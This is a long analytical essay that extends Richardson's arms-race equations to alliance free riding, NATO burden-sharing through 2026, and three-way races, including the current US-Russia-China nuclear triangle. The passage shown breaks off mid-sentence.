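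The lead shrank because Germany's budget jumped by 40% in a single year. Stevenson traces the jump to the First Balkan War of 1912–13, in which Serbia and Montenegro, both under Russia's protection, seized Ottoman territory and threatened Austria-Hungary's southern frontier. Germany responded with the army law of 1913, and France then lengthened its military service from two years to three. The Agadir crisis over Morocco in 1911 had already led Germany to put its army ahead of its navy. A series of increasingly serious crises would make budgets accelerate much as they do in Richardson's equations, but in the equations a crisis would be a sudden change in g or h, which Richardson held constant.

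Russia also rearmed because it had more money. After its defeat by Japan in 1905 it had four years of poor harvests, but a run of good ones after 1909 filled the treasury, and the government spent much of the extra revenue on rearmament. The army reorganization of 1910, which Stevenson considers the best candidate for the start of the race, was meant to make the army more efficient against any enemy, not specifically Germany and Austria-Hungary. In Richardson's terms, this looks more like a fall in Russia's fatigue coefficient than a reaction to another country.

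Some of the German money went on a naval race with Britain, which the four budgets leave out. Germany's priority was its fleet until the winter of 1911–12. When a member of one bloc also has a rival outside the other bloc, adding its whole budget to its bloc's total counts arms that the other bloc didn't provoke.

Stevenson compares three explanations of the land race: new technology, domestic politics and reaction to rivals. He finds that reaction fits best when considered in the context of the crises and the shifting balance of power. He bases this on cabinet papers and parliamentary debates in which governments gave their reasons for arming. This evidence supports Richardson's mechanism better than Richardson's own graph does, but it doesn't support the constant coefficients, and reaction alone can't explain how the spiral began.

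The totals also don't show how the allies shared the burden. From 1909 to 1913 Germany's budget grew by 51% and Austria-Hungary's by only 29%. The governments of Austria and Hungary, the empire's two halves, had resisted a larger army for years, partly for financial reasons. But a government with a powerful ally may also spend less because its ally is spending more, and Richardson's zeros exclude this effect.

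## Free riding when allies' arms count as one's own

Economists call it free riding when a government spends less on arms because an ally is armed. Richardson set the coefficients between allies to zero, and free riding makes them negative. In the equations, this lowers arms on both sides of a race between blocs, but it also weakens whatever determines which ally does the arming.

### Two conditions for a stable race

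Take two blocs of m identical nations. Each nation has a fatigue coefficient α and a grievance g, and reacts at k to every member of the other bloc. For each unit that an ally holds, it now also cuts its own arming by s, the ally substitution. If the two blocs' total arms are X and Y, the equation for the first nation in bloc X is

dx₁/dt = −αx₁ − s(x₂ + … + xₘ) + kY + g

Add up the equations for all m allies. Each ally's arms appear once with its own fatigue and m − 1 times as a reason for the others to arm less, so

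dX/dt = −[α + (m − 1)s]X + mkY + mg

This is Richardson's two-nation equation with the substitution added to the fatigue. The other bloc has the same equation with X and Y exchanged, so the bloc totals settle when

α + (m − 1)s > mk

To see how the allies divide the arms among themselves, subtract one ally's equation from another's. Their grievances, their reactions to the rival bloc and their responses to any third ally all cancel, leaving

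d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = −(α − s)(x₁ − x₂)

The gap between two allies therefore closes only when

α > s

More substitution makes the bloc totals settle faster, but it makes the split between allies settle more slowly. For two blocs of two nations with α = 1, k = 0.4 and g = 1, each bloc's total settles at 2/(0.2 + s):

| s | Each bloc's total | Each ally | Growth rate of the totals' distance from balance | Growth rate of the gap between allies |
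|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 1.43 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.67 | undetermined | −1.2 | 0 |

At s = 0.5, both blocs have over 70% fewer arms than they would if allies ignored each other's arms. Each nation arms less because its ally is armed. The rival bloc then has less to react to, so it also arms less, which leads the first bloc to reduce its arms further.

At s = 1 the allies pool their arms completely, so an ally's unit slows a nation's arming as much as one of its own. Both allies stop adding arms once their total reaches 1.67 units, whether they hold half each or one of them holds everything. With full pooling, a bloc arms like a single nation, however many members it has. Two single nations with the same coefficients also settle at 1.67 units each.

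Substitution can also stop a runaway race. At k = 0.4, two blocs of three run away if allies ignore each other's arms, but their totals settle if s is above 0.1. If s is at least as large as k, and both are smaller than α, the totals settle however many allies each side has, because each new ally reduces its partners' arming at least as much as each new enemy increases it.

The tests for races without negative reactions no longer apply. Suppose s is 1.2 in the two-against-two example. Each nation's reactions now add up to 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which is less than its fatigue of 1, so the race appears to pass the row-sum test. But the gap between allies grows at a rate of 0.2 per year. A safe version of the test ignores the minus signs and requires fatigue to exceed s + 2k, but it is too strict because it rejects s = 0.5, where the race is stable.

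Arms that start above zero can also fall below it, since a nation with no arms may still want to cut in response to a well-armed ally. For ordinary weapons, we have to add a rule that a nation at zero stays there until it has a reason to arm. With this rule and s = 1.2, the gap stops growing when one ally in each bloc has disarmed and the other does all the arming. In Beckmann and colleagues' example of two allies against a common enemy, the substitution coefficient is twice the fatigue coefficient, so part of the growth also comes from the two allies' arms moving apart.

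### When one ally cares more than the other

Now let the allies differ. In each bloc, A has a grievance of 1.2 and B has one of 0.8, so the average is still 1. With full pooling, the equation for the gap between them becomes

d(x_A − x_B)/dt = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4

Nothing in this equation slows the gap's growth. If A and B start with 0.83 units each, the bloc's total stays at 1.67 while A gains 0.2 units a year and B loses the same amount. After a little over four years, B has no arms left. A then builds up to 2 units by itself and stays there.

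B has no reason to rearm. With the other bloc also at 2 units, A wants its side to have 0.4 × 2 + 1.2 = 2 units in total, and B wants 0.4 × 2 + 0.8 = 1.6, which A's arms alone already exceed. A therefore pays for all of the bloc's arms, although its grievance is only one and a half times B's.

Partial substitution exaggerates the difference between the allies less than full substitution does. At s = 0 the two allies settle at 5.2 and 4.8 units, and at s = 0.5 at about 1.83 and 1.03. B holds no arms once s reaches 0.8, so one ally can end up supplying all the arms even when pooling is incomplete.

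### Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser reached the same result without Richardson's equations. They treat an alliance as a producer of a public good. A good is public if nobody can practically keep those who don't pay from enjoying it, or if one more user takes little or nothing away from the others. Deterrence has both properties. They argue that once NATO was defending Germany and France, defending Belgium cost it almost nothing extra.

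Each ally in their model chooses its own spending and takes its allies' spending as given. Free protection acts like extra income, since the ally can have the same defence and more of everything else. It usually takes only part of this gain as extra defence and uses the rest for other things, so its own military budget falls. A reaction curve shows how much an ally spends for each amount the others spend, and the alliance is in balance where all the curves meet.

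In Richardson's terms, the slope of that curve is −s/α. If an ally permanently adds one unit, a nation eventually cuts its own arms by s/α units, provided the rival bloc's arms stay the same. The theory implies this fraction should be large. A government that would spend three cents of an extra dollar of national income on defence should cut its own defence budget by 97 cents when an ally spends an extra dollar. Olson and Zeckhauser expected income to matter more than this arithmetic suggests, partly because governments find it hard to raise taxes far above their usual level.

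To show the extreme case, they ignore income effects and imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis values defence more and would buy more of it if it were alone. Once Big Atlantis has bought that amount, Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none. The same happened to A and B with s = α. If s is larger than α, a country would cut its arms by more than one unit for each unit its ally adds. The point where the curves meet may then be unstable, and one country tends to supply everything.

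Their main prediction is that large allies will provide more than their share of the defence. Suppose Big Atlantis has twice the population of Little Atlantis, with the same income per head and the same tastes, and supplies twice as much defence. Both get the same total protection, but another unit is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis because it has twice as many people to protect. The unit costs both the same, so Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis less.

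The alliance as a whole also buys too few arms. An ally pays the full cost of each unit it buys but ignores the unit's value to its partners. If two allies each value the next unit at 60% of its cost, neither will buy it, although together they value it at 120%.

The theory allows an exception for extreme danger, when governments may put all the gain from allied help into more defence. Britain did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew. In the equations, s was zero or even negative during those years.

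### The test on NATO in 1964

If large allies carry a disproportionate burden, they will spend a higher percentage of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser used 1964 figures to rank fourteen NATO members by gross national product and by the share of it spent on defence. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9.0%, and Luxembourg came last in both, spending 1.7%. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical and about 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.49, barely significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation for 1960 was 0.635, and differences in income per head did not explain the result.

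The correlation depends heavily on Portugal and the United States. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest burden, at 7.7%, because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. The correlation rises to 0.73 if only Portugal is left out, and falls to 0.36 if only the United States is, which could easily be chance with thirteen countries. The 1964 figures therefore show that the United States spent far more than its allies, but they are weaker evidence that burden generally rises with the size of the economy.

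A comparison with NATO's shared infrastructure is more persuasive. The allies paid for pipelines, depots and similar facilities according to negotiated percentages, so a government that wanted another pipeline paid only part of its cost. The theory predicts that large allies will not tend to pay more than their share under such an arrangement. The correlation between national income and the percentage of it spent on infrastructure was negative (−0.538). The United States had about 63% of the allies' combined income in 1960 and accounted for 74% of their combined military budgets, but it paid only 37% of the infrastructure costs. However, the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries, so European allies also had selfish reasons to pay for them.

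### Arms that mainly protect their owner

Portugal's colonial wars point to the main objection to the public-good model. From the 1970s, the economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors developed an alternative, the joint-product model, in which one military budget produces several benefits. Nuclear missiles may deter an attack on any ally. Troops can defend an ally's border, but not while guarding another. Forces that put down a rebellion or guard a coast against smugglers benefit only the country that pays for them.

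Olson and Zeckhauser had already acknowledged these private benefits and expected them to reduce free riding. Sandler and his co-authors focused on the mix of public and private benefits. Allies should free ride less when more of the benefits they buy are private, and each ally's burden should then depend on its own benefits instead of its size.

The equations can include private benefits by setting s = θα, where θ is the fraction of an ally's arms that is as useful to a nation as its own. The row with s = 0.5 in the table above describes allies for whom this fraction is one half. As long as θ is below 1, α exceeds s and the gap between the allies settles. Private benefits explain why real allies have fairly predictable military budgets, whereas pure pooling would leave the division of spending undetermined or give the whole bill to the ally that cares most.

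The joint-product model also offers an explanation for why the correlation between size and burden in NATO largely disappeared after 1967 and was still absent in the 1990s. In 1967 the alliance officially replaced massive nuclear retaliation with flexible response, under which it planned to meet an attack with conventional forces first. An ally could no longer rely so completely on American missiles, and the troops it needed mostly protected its own territory.

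### Later evidence on free riding

Researchers disagree about the period since 2002. Some tests show a clear return of the size effect, as the largest allies again did most of the work in wars far from Europe. Others show no relation between an ally's GDP and the share of it spent on defence, even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Based on spending estimates from NATO (2025), the rank correlation between GDP and defence share in 2024 was only about 0.25 for the same fourteen countries as in 1964, and 0.08 for all 31 allies with armed forces. Italy, Canada and Spain have large economies but spent some of the smallest shares of GDP on defence, while Estonia and Latvia, with two of the smallest economies, spent some of the largest.

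Allies may still be free riding even if the rank test shows no size effect. The test compares countries in a single year, whereas substitution is how one country's spending changes when another's does. Measuring substitution requires data over time, both for NATO and for the Arab states that faced Israel.

George and Sandler (2018), in *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015*, related each ally's military spending to a weighted sum of its allies' spending. They used a spatial panel, which follows many countries over many years and gives some pairs more weight than others. One version gave weight to allies that share a border and added American spending for every ally. Another gave more weight to nearby allies. A negative coefficient on the sum means that an ally spends less when its partners spend more. They found that free riding was prevalent over the whole period and in two shorter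 periods starting in 1991 and 1999.

In *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, George and Sandler (2024) divided spending from 1991 to 2022 into categories and found that free riding was greatest for equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel. This order makes sense if allies can send aircraft to help a country more easily than they can send soldiers stationed at home. Governments may also just find it easier to postpone buying a fighter than to dismiss troops.

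These results establish the sign of s better than its size. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* objects that the earlier spatial studies report significant negative coefficients without converting them into a meaningful measure of free riding. In the two-against-two example, an estimate of either s = 0.05 or s = 0.9 could be statistically significant with enough data, but each bloc would have 8 units in the first case and about 1.8 in the second.

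The other objection, which the preprint *Free Riding Reconsidered* (2023) also makes, is that these studies don't properly allow for the influence of past budgets. Military budgets change slowly, because governments have contracts to honour and soldiers to pay. In Richardson's equations, an ally's extra unit reduces a nation's arming by s per year at first, and the total reduction eventually reaches s/α units. A model that leaves out last year's budget can't separate the initial effect from the eventual one.

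The findings also depend on how military spending is measured. Studies that use spending as a share of GDP generally find that neighbouring countries' burdens rise and fall together, the opposite of what free riding would predict. A common enemy can produce this pattern by frightening all the allies at once. All their budgets may then rise, even if each ally spends somewhat less than it would have if the others had not increased theirs.

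### The Hague pledge and the figures for 2026

The years since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine illustrate the problem. According to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States increased its military spending by nearly $59 billion after inflation between 2022 and 2025. If its allies had strongly substituted American arms for their own and faced no new threat, they should have cut their spending. Instead, every ally except Greece raised its spending, and the European allies and Canada together raised theirs by 54%.

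At their 2025 summit in The Hague, the allies agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035, though Spain obtained an exemption. The previous target of 2% dated from 2006, and national leaders committed to it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. NATO divides the new target into at least 3.5% for core military needs and up to 1.5% for related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. Governments must submit annual plans, and the alliance will review the spending path in 2029.

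Spending by the European allies and Canada rose by nearly 20% in 2025, according to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026). It is due to rise by another 11% in 2026, from $571 billion to $634 billion, compared with $850 billion for the United States, as Tu.no's *Rapport* (2026) relates from the alliance's July figures. These are the expected shares of GDP for some of the allies, taken from ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), an Estonian think tank's review of the same data, and from Lrytas' *NATO skelbia narių išlaidas gynybai pagal BVP* (2026):

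| Ally | Core defence spending in 2026, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33 |
| Estonia | 5.11 |
| Latvia | 4.92 |
| Poland | 4.68 |
| Greece | 3.65 |
| United States | 3.17 |
| Germany | 2.69 |
| United Kingdom | 2.56 |
| France | 2.2 |
| Slovenia | 1.61 |

Allies' budget plans somewhat overstate what they end up spending. NATO (2026) announced in March 2026 that every ally had spent at least 2% of GDP on defence in 2025. By July, when figures for actual spending were available, ICDS found that Czechia, Slovenia and Albania had spent less than that.

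The simple prediction about size fails at the top of the table, where the three Baltic states have some of the smallest economies in the alliance and the highest burdens. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for such exceptions. A country on the enemy's border may value defence more, and in their theory an ally that values defence more pays more, whatever its reason. But this alone doesn't explain Lithuania's spending. In 2025 its whole military budget was about 0.2% of the alliance's total, so if defence were a pure public good, Lithuania could have saved that money with almost no loss of protection. Its spending makes more sense if forces on its own border protect it in a way that distant allies' forces do not, as in the joint-product model.

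Lithuania may also doubt that its allies would arrive in time. This doubt has the same effect in the equations as private benefits, because a government that expects only half of its ally's forces to come counts only half of them.

The American share of the alliance's military spending has become less disproportionate. The United States paid 70% in 2021 and will pay 57% in 2026, with about 52% of the allies' combined GDP. Its share of NATO's common funds, which pay for joint operations and the command structure, is only 14.9%, according to CSIS. As with infrastructure in 1960, smaller allies still pay a larger proportion of their income when a formula divides the cost.

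Part of the shift came from the United States, which spent 3.71% of GDP on defence in 2014 and now spends about 3.2%, according to *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence?* (Jassem, 2026). Most of it came from the other allies, whose spending has roughly doubled since 2014, adjusted for inflation. These figures can't separate the effect of Russian aggression from that of American pressure, since both increased over the same period.

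### Fewer arms or a weaker alliance

Olson and Zeckhauser regarded free riding as a defect because it leaves an alliance with less defence than its members would like. Their model holds the enemy's arms fixed. If the enemy reacts to the allies' arms, free riding also reduces the threat the allies face and may benefit both sides.

The balance between blocs depends on which one free rides. Suppose that in the two-against-two example the allies in bloc X substitute at s = 0.5 and those in bloc Y ignore each other's arms. X settles at 4.2 units and Y at 5.3. Both hold far less than the 10 they would have without any free riding, but Y has 28% more than X. If X's members stop free riding, X adds 5.8 units and Y adds 4.7 in response, which makes them equal at 10.

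Whether that is worth the money depends on how dangerous the original gap was. An alliance with ample reserves can safely be outspent a little, and its free riding mostly saves both sides money. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an alliance whose frontline members could lose territory before help arrived.

Ending free riding can also destabilize an arms race. With k = 0.4, the two blocs of three described earlier settle only if s is above 0.1. If every government on both sides agreed to ignore its allies' contributions, s would be zero. Each alliance would have solved its burden-sharing problem, but both sides' arms would grow without limit.

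The Hague pledge need not have this effect. If governments spent a fixed share of GDP whatever anyone else did, they would respond to neither allies nor rivals, and both s and k would be zero. But governments still react to Russia, now partly through occasional changes in the target. National leaders committed to 2% in 2014 and raised the target in 2025 with Russia in mind, and the 2029 review will take account of the "strategic environment".

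Olson and Zeckhauser also warned that American attempts to make allies pay "fair" shares would probably divide the alliance. They expected these attempts to fail, because small contributions reflected national interests and not a lack of moral fibre. They thought a large ally can't credibly threaten to stop defending a small one, since it would lose too much itself.

Recent events support the part about division more clearly than the part about failure. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, criticised allies that lacked a credible plan and said that American "dues" would depend on others meeting their targets. If he meant the common funds, the money at stake was less than a thousandth of US defence spending. Allies had more reason to fear the six-month review of American forces in Europe that he also announced. Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity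 as defence spending risks persist* (2026) describes friction at the July summit over burden-sharing, the war with Iran and American designs on Greenland. Most allies were nevertheless spending more, though Reuters' *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) found that progress was uneven and some budgets were already under strain.

An alliance can become better armed because its members trust each other less. Olson and Zeckhauser called this a paradox. Suspicion gives each ally private reasons to keep larger forces, although the allies then coordinate them less well. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026) describes European allies and Canada as spending more to fill the gaps left by a declining American role, which corresponds to a fall in s in the equations.

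In the same two-against-two example, arms rise as allies lose trust in each other. Each bloc holds 1.67 units with complete pooling and 10 when allies ignore each other's arms. If allies begin to fear each other slightly, and react to each other's arms at a rate of 0.1, each bloc holds 20. At 0.2, arms no longer settle. Distrust may therefore give an alliance the larger forces its leaders have asked for, but it does so by moving the whole race towards runaway growth.

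## Three-way races from the Cold War triangle to today's nuclear powers

Three powers can't each hold as many weapons as the other two put together. If their arms are A, B and C, the three ambitions are:

A ≥ B + C

B ≥ A + C

C ≥ A + B

Adding the three inequalities gives A + B + C ≥ 2(A + B + C), which is true only if nobody has any arms. Adding just the first two gives 0 ≥ 2C, so A and B can both succeed only if C is disarmed. Two rivals on their own can both succeed, because A ≥ B and B ≥ A both hold when the two are equal.

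This limits Richardson's conclusion that rivalry alone can't explain arms races, which he drew from two nations reacting only to the gap between their arsenals. Suppose that each of three nations closes the gap between its own arms and the other two's combined arms at a rate K, while fatigue works as before:

dx₁/dt = K(x₂ + x₃ − x₁) − αx₁ + g

In the sum of the three equations, each nation's arms appear twice as something to match and once as arms already held. The total T therefore follows

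dT/dt = (K − α)T + 3g

The K terms cancel when there are two nations, leaving only fatigue, but they don't cancel when there are three, and the race runs away if K is larger than α. So rivalry alone can drive a three-nation race if governments compare themselves with their rivals' combined strength. If each compares itself with the average of the other two, the K terms cancel again.

### Hunter's three models

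The psychologist John Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, modelled three cases in which nations form alliances or fear them. When every nation fears an alliance of the other two, arms levels grow explosively. When two nations openly ally against the third, arms levels rise until the weaker side approaches parity, and then both sides reduce them. In the third case, one nation signs a secret treaty with each of the others and starts to disarm at once. The other two race until the weaker reaches parity, and then both cut back.

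We can run the same three cases in Richardson's equations, with α = 1, k = 0.6 and a grievance of 1, and with zeros between allies:

| Case | Hunter's prediction | Dominant eigenvalue | Where arms settle in Richardson's equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All against all | Explosion | +0.2 | runaway |
| A and B allied against C | Rise to near parity, then a fall on both sides | −0.15 | 5.7 for each ally, 7.9 for C |
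| C has secret treaties with A and B | C disarms; A and B rise to parity, then fall | −0.4 | 2.5 each for A and B, 1 for C |

With these coefficients, the two approaches give unlimited growth in the same cases but differ in the others. In those other cases, arms in Richardson's equations rise from zero to the balance point and stay there, so nobody cuts back afterwards. Parity has no special role in the equations. In the second row, for example, the allies end up with 11.4 units between them and C with 7.9.

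Hunter concluded that two-way races would escalate forever only if the nations feared third-party alliances. This holds in the version of Richardson's model where nations react to gaps, but not in the original, where two nations with k = 1.2 escalate forever even with no third nation to fear.

The secret treaties benefit C only while they stay secret. If A and B found out and stopped trusting C, all three would be back in the first row, and C would enter the runaway race with 1 unit while A and B had 2.5 each.

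### Do three-way races exist?

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that there had never been a three-way arms race, and that the apparent examples were sets of two-sided races. Zagare doubts this and cites two replies. D. C. Watt pointed to the naval competition between Britain, the United States and Japan after the First World War. Colin Gray pointed to the early 1890s, when Britain was building warships against France and Russia while France also had to consider Italy and Germany. Gray thought these naval building standards were too complex to split into pairs.

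The dispute matters because a three-way race would be much safer if it were really a bundle of separate pairs. In Richardson's equations, a nation's arms count against all its rivals at once. If each nation instead kept a separate force for each rival, useless against anyone else, the three pairs would be independent races. With k = 0.6, each force would settle at 2.5 units, each nation would hold 5 in total, and the triplet would no longer be unstable.

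Border fortresses are close to this case, but long-range nuclear missiles aren't, and neither are battleships, which a navy can send from one sea to another. Huntington's claim is therefore most plausible for armies on separate frontiers, which is why both replies rely on navies.

The best-studied candidate for a three-way arms race during the Cold War is the one between the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Goldstein and Freeman examined how the three behaved towards one another between 1948 and 1989 in *Three-Way Street* (1990). They found strategic reciprocity, meaning that one country's cooperative initiatives tended to draw cooperation from the others. They also found that bureaucratic routine explained much of what each government did, and that the three relationships influenced each other unevenly.

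The links between these relationships are evidence against treating them as separate pairs, at least in diplomacy. But these studies measure conduct, not stocks of weapons. A government can return a friendly visit and keep building missiles, so the strength of diplomatic reciprocity can't be used as a reaction coefficient for arms.

### When two can pause without the third

In Zagare's three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each state's payoff depends on how many of them pause:

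| States that pause | Payoff to each state that pauses | Payoff to each state that arms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A state gains 1/3 by arming rather than pausing, whatever the other two do. In this model, each state that pauses creates 2 units of benefit, such as lower tension and a smaller risk of war, which all three states share equally, including any that arm. The state that pauses gives up 1 unit and gets back only 2/3, so it loses 1/3.

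More generally, let r be the ratio of the benefit to the cost, here 2. If m out of n states pause, each of them receives rm/n − 1. This is positive when

m > n/r

With three states and r = 2, n/r is 1.5, so two states gain by pausing even if the third keeps arming. If r falls to 1.4, n/r rises to 2.14 and a pair no longer gains. Two states with no third rival would each gain 0.4 from a joint pause at r = 1.4. The difference arises because the third state receives a third of the benefits without pausing.

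Even at r = 2 the pair is fragile, since either member can double its payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by going back to arming. Something outside the game has to hold them together, such as a shock that gives them a shared problem. But if the pair holds, it can bring in the third state. While the third state arms, the payoffs are 1/3, 1/3 and 4/3, which add up to 2. If all three pause, the total is 3. The pair can then offer the third state 5/3 to join and still have 2/3 each, which leaves all three better off. Zagare takes this result from Norman Schofield, who assumed that states can transfer payoffs to one another as if they were money.

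Zagare sees this process in the naval conferences between the world wars. At Washington in 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that nobody build capital ships for ten years and that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap ships until their tonnage was in the ratio 5:5:3. Britain and the United States quickly agreed. Japan held out for 10:10:7. It accepted the lower ratio after the other two let it scrap the old battleship *Settsu* instead of the new *Mutsu* and promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific.

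The ratio also avoided the parity problem. Britain and the United States each accepted 5 units against a combined 8 for the other two powers. This was a large concession for Britain, which had once built its fleet to match the next two navies combined.

In 1927 the same powers met in Geneva to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The British and Americans wanted parity with each other but couldn't agree on what counted as parity, so no pair formed and the conference failed. In 1929 they found a formula for comparing large cruisers with small ones, and the London conference of 1930 set limits for all three. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the treaties expired two years later.

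The three conferences fit the theory, since the third power joined whenever the first two had agreed. However, Zagare chose them as illustrations, and nobody has measured r for any of them. The 1927 conference could also have failed over a technical dispute about how to count ships, which might have ended a two-power conference just as easily.

Results from laboratory experiments are mixed. People cooperate less in three-person Prisoner's Dilemmas than in two-person ones, and less still as groups get larger. But Zagare also cites an experiment in which larger groups cooperated more, because the gain from universal cooperation grew faster than the size of the group. So a third power does less harm to arms control if its participation makes the agreement much more valuable.

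### Bargains that fail only with three

Zagare's states fail to cooperate because each can gain by defecting. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that three states may fail to agree even if they know everything about each other and always keep their promises. In the standard theory, this can't happen with two states. War harms both, so there is always some settlement they both prefer to fighting.

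In Gallop's model, three states dispute a policy that can take any value on a line. Each state has an ideal value and loses more the further the outcome is from that value. Fighting adds a further loss, and the winner of a war sets the policy at its ideal. In an invented example of how agreement can fail, three equally strong states have ideal values of 0, 10 and 100, and fighting would add losses of 5, 20 and 35 respectively.

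1. If the first state attacks the second, the policy ends up at 0 or 10 with equal chances. The first state's expected loss is 5, plus 5 for the war, so it will refuse any settlement above 10.
2. If the third state attacks the first, the policy ends up at 100 or 0. The third state's expected loss is 50, plus 35 for the war, so it will refuse any settlement below 15.
3. No number is both at most 10 and at least 15. Whatever anyone proposes, some state prefers to attack.

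In each war, the state left out stays out because joining would do it more harm than good. Yet any two of these states would reach a settlement if the other one didn't exist. The first and third, for instance, would both accept anything from 15 to 55. The first state refuses such a compromise only because it can instead fight a neighbour with similar aims and shut out the state whose aims it dislikes. As with the unstable triplet, the problem doesn't appear in any pair considered alone.

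A third state can also keep the peace. If fighting reduces the third state's payoff by 30 instead of 35, it will join the war when the first state attacks the second. The first state then risks ending up with a policy of 100 and will accept any settlement up to about 42. The third state will accept anything above 20, so there is now a wide range of settlements that both would accept.

Gallop reports that military disputes with more than two participants have led to war about 15% of the time, compared with 2% for disputes between two. Serious disputes probably attract more participants, so the gap doesn't show that adding participants causes war. Gallop's model also applies only to disputes over a shared policy. When states divide something that each can keep for itself, such as territory, Gallop finds that an acceptable division always exists, even among three states.

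*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) compares the eastern Mediterranean after Alexander the Great with two periods of divided China, and concludes that systems of three great powers were more warlike than others. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. Motin argues that three is a dangerous number because any two powers that stop fearing each other can crush the third. An older argument, which Motin attributes to Harrison Wagner, holds that three is a safe number. On this view, no power would attack another, because the third would have to rescue the victim or face a much stronger enemy alone.

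We can't conclude much about states with nuclear weapons from three ancient systems. Motin leaves out the Cold War triangle, arguing that China wasn't yet a great power because it had no nuclear force certain to survive a first strike. By the same test, China is now a great power, alongside the United States and Russia.

### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, keep a running count of nuclear weapons. Its current version gives these estimates for 2026:

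| | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Stockpile plus retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

The United States has 74% as many stockpiled warheads as Russia and China combined, but 97% as many deployed warheads. Russia's stockpile is slightly larger than those of the United States and China combined, partly because it includes almost 1,800 shorter-range weapons.

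Only China is expanding its nuclear stockpile quickly, and its growth slowed in 2025. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that the stockpile grew from about 600 to 620 warheads that year. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which would require adding about 95 a year for four years.

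China could do so, since it has built three new fields of missile silos and already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either rival. But American agencies have overestimated its arsenal before. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the US Defense Intelligence Agency suggested in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. Its 2022 projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035 has not appeared in the three annual reports since.

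No treaty now limits any of these arsenals. New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said they would keep to its main limits as long as Washington did. President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to those limits, and the Trump administration called for a new agreement that would include China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which have now passed.

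Under the treaty, each side could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and both declared their deployed forces. Kristensen and Korda now have to estimate numbers that they could once take from the declarations. Governments have spy satellites and other secret sources, but they have lost the inspections. A government that is unsure of a rival's arsenal may react to the highest plausible figure.

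Trump called for three-way arms control talks after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*, 2026). The three presidents then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but their statement contains no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The omission may be significant, but Trump said the same day that China was still asking for an American cut of 2,000 warheads.

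### Forces against both rivals at once

In this triangle, Russia and China each aim to deter the United States but largely not each other. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who used to run the defence ministry's treaty department, described the pattern to Newsweek: Russia deters the United States, Britain and France; the United States deters Russia and China; and China deters the United States and India.

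That is the basis of the American case for a larger force. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of 2026 warns of a "simultaneity problem", in which adversaries act together in several regions. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) quotes the analyst Nicolò Fasola, who thinks the worry extends to nuclear weapons because Moscow and Beijing aren't deterring each other. If Washington used most of its warheads in a war with one, it might have too few left to deter the other. Hans Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that some in Russia like China's build-up because it helps Russia stand up to the United States.

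The United States could quickly load many of its about 1,930 reserve warheads onto existing missiles and bombers, now that New START no longer forbids it. Kristensen and Korda report that the Biden administration signalled it might change the US posture in response to Russia and China, possibly by uploading some or all of the reserve. It never did, and neither did the Trump administration in 2025.

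If the United States aims to match both rivals combined, the parity problem returns, because Russia wants equality with the United States. Buzhinsky says that arms control should be "an agreement between equals". If Washington raised its stockpile from 3,700 to 5,020, the Russian and Chinese total, Russia would follow to 5,020, and the combined Russian and Chinese total would rise to 5,640. Each further round would add 620 warheads, the size of China's stockpile, even if China never built another one. If China reached 1,000, each round would add 1,000.

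As long as China doesn't react, this growth is steady. If it reacts to the American build-up at all, the growth becomes exponential. With all fatigue coefficients at 1, and Russia and China ignoring each other, the race is stable only when

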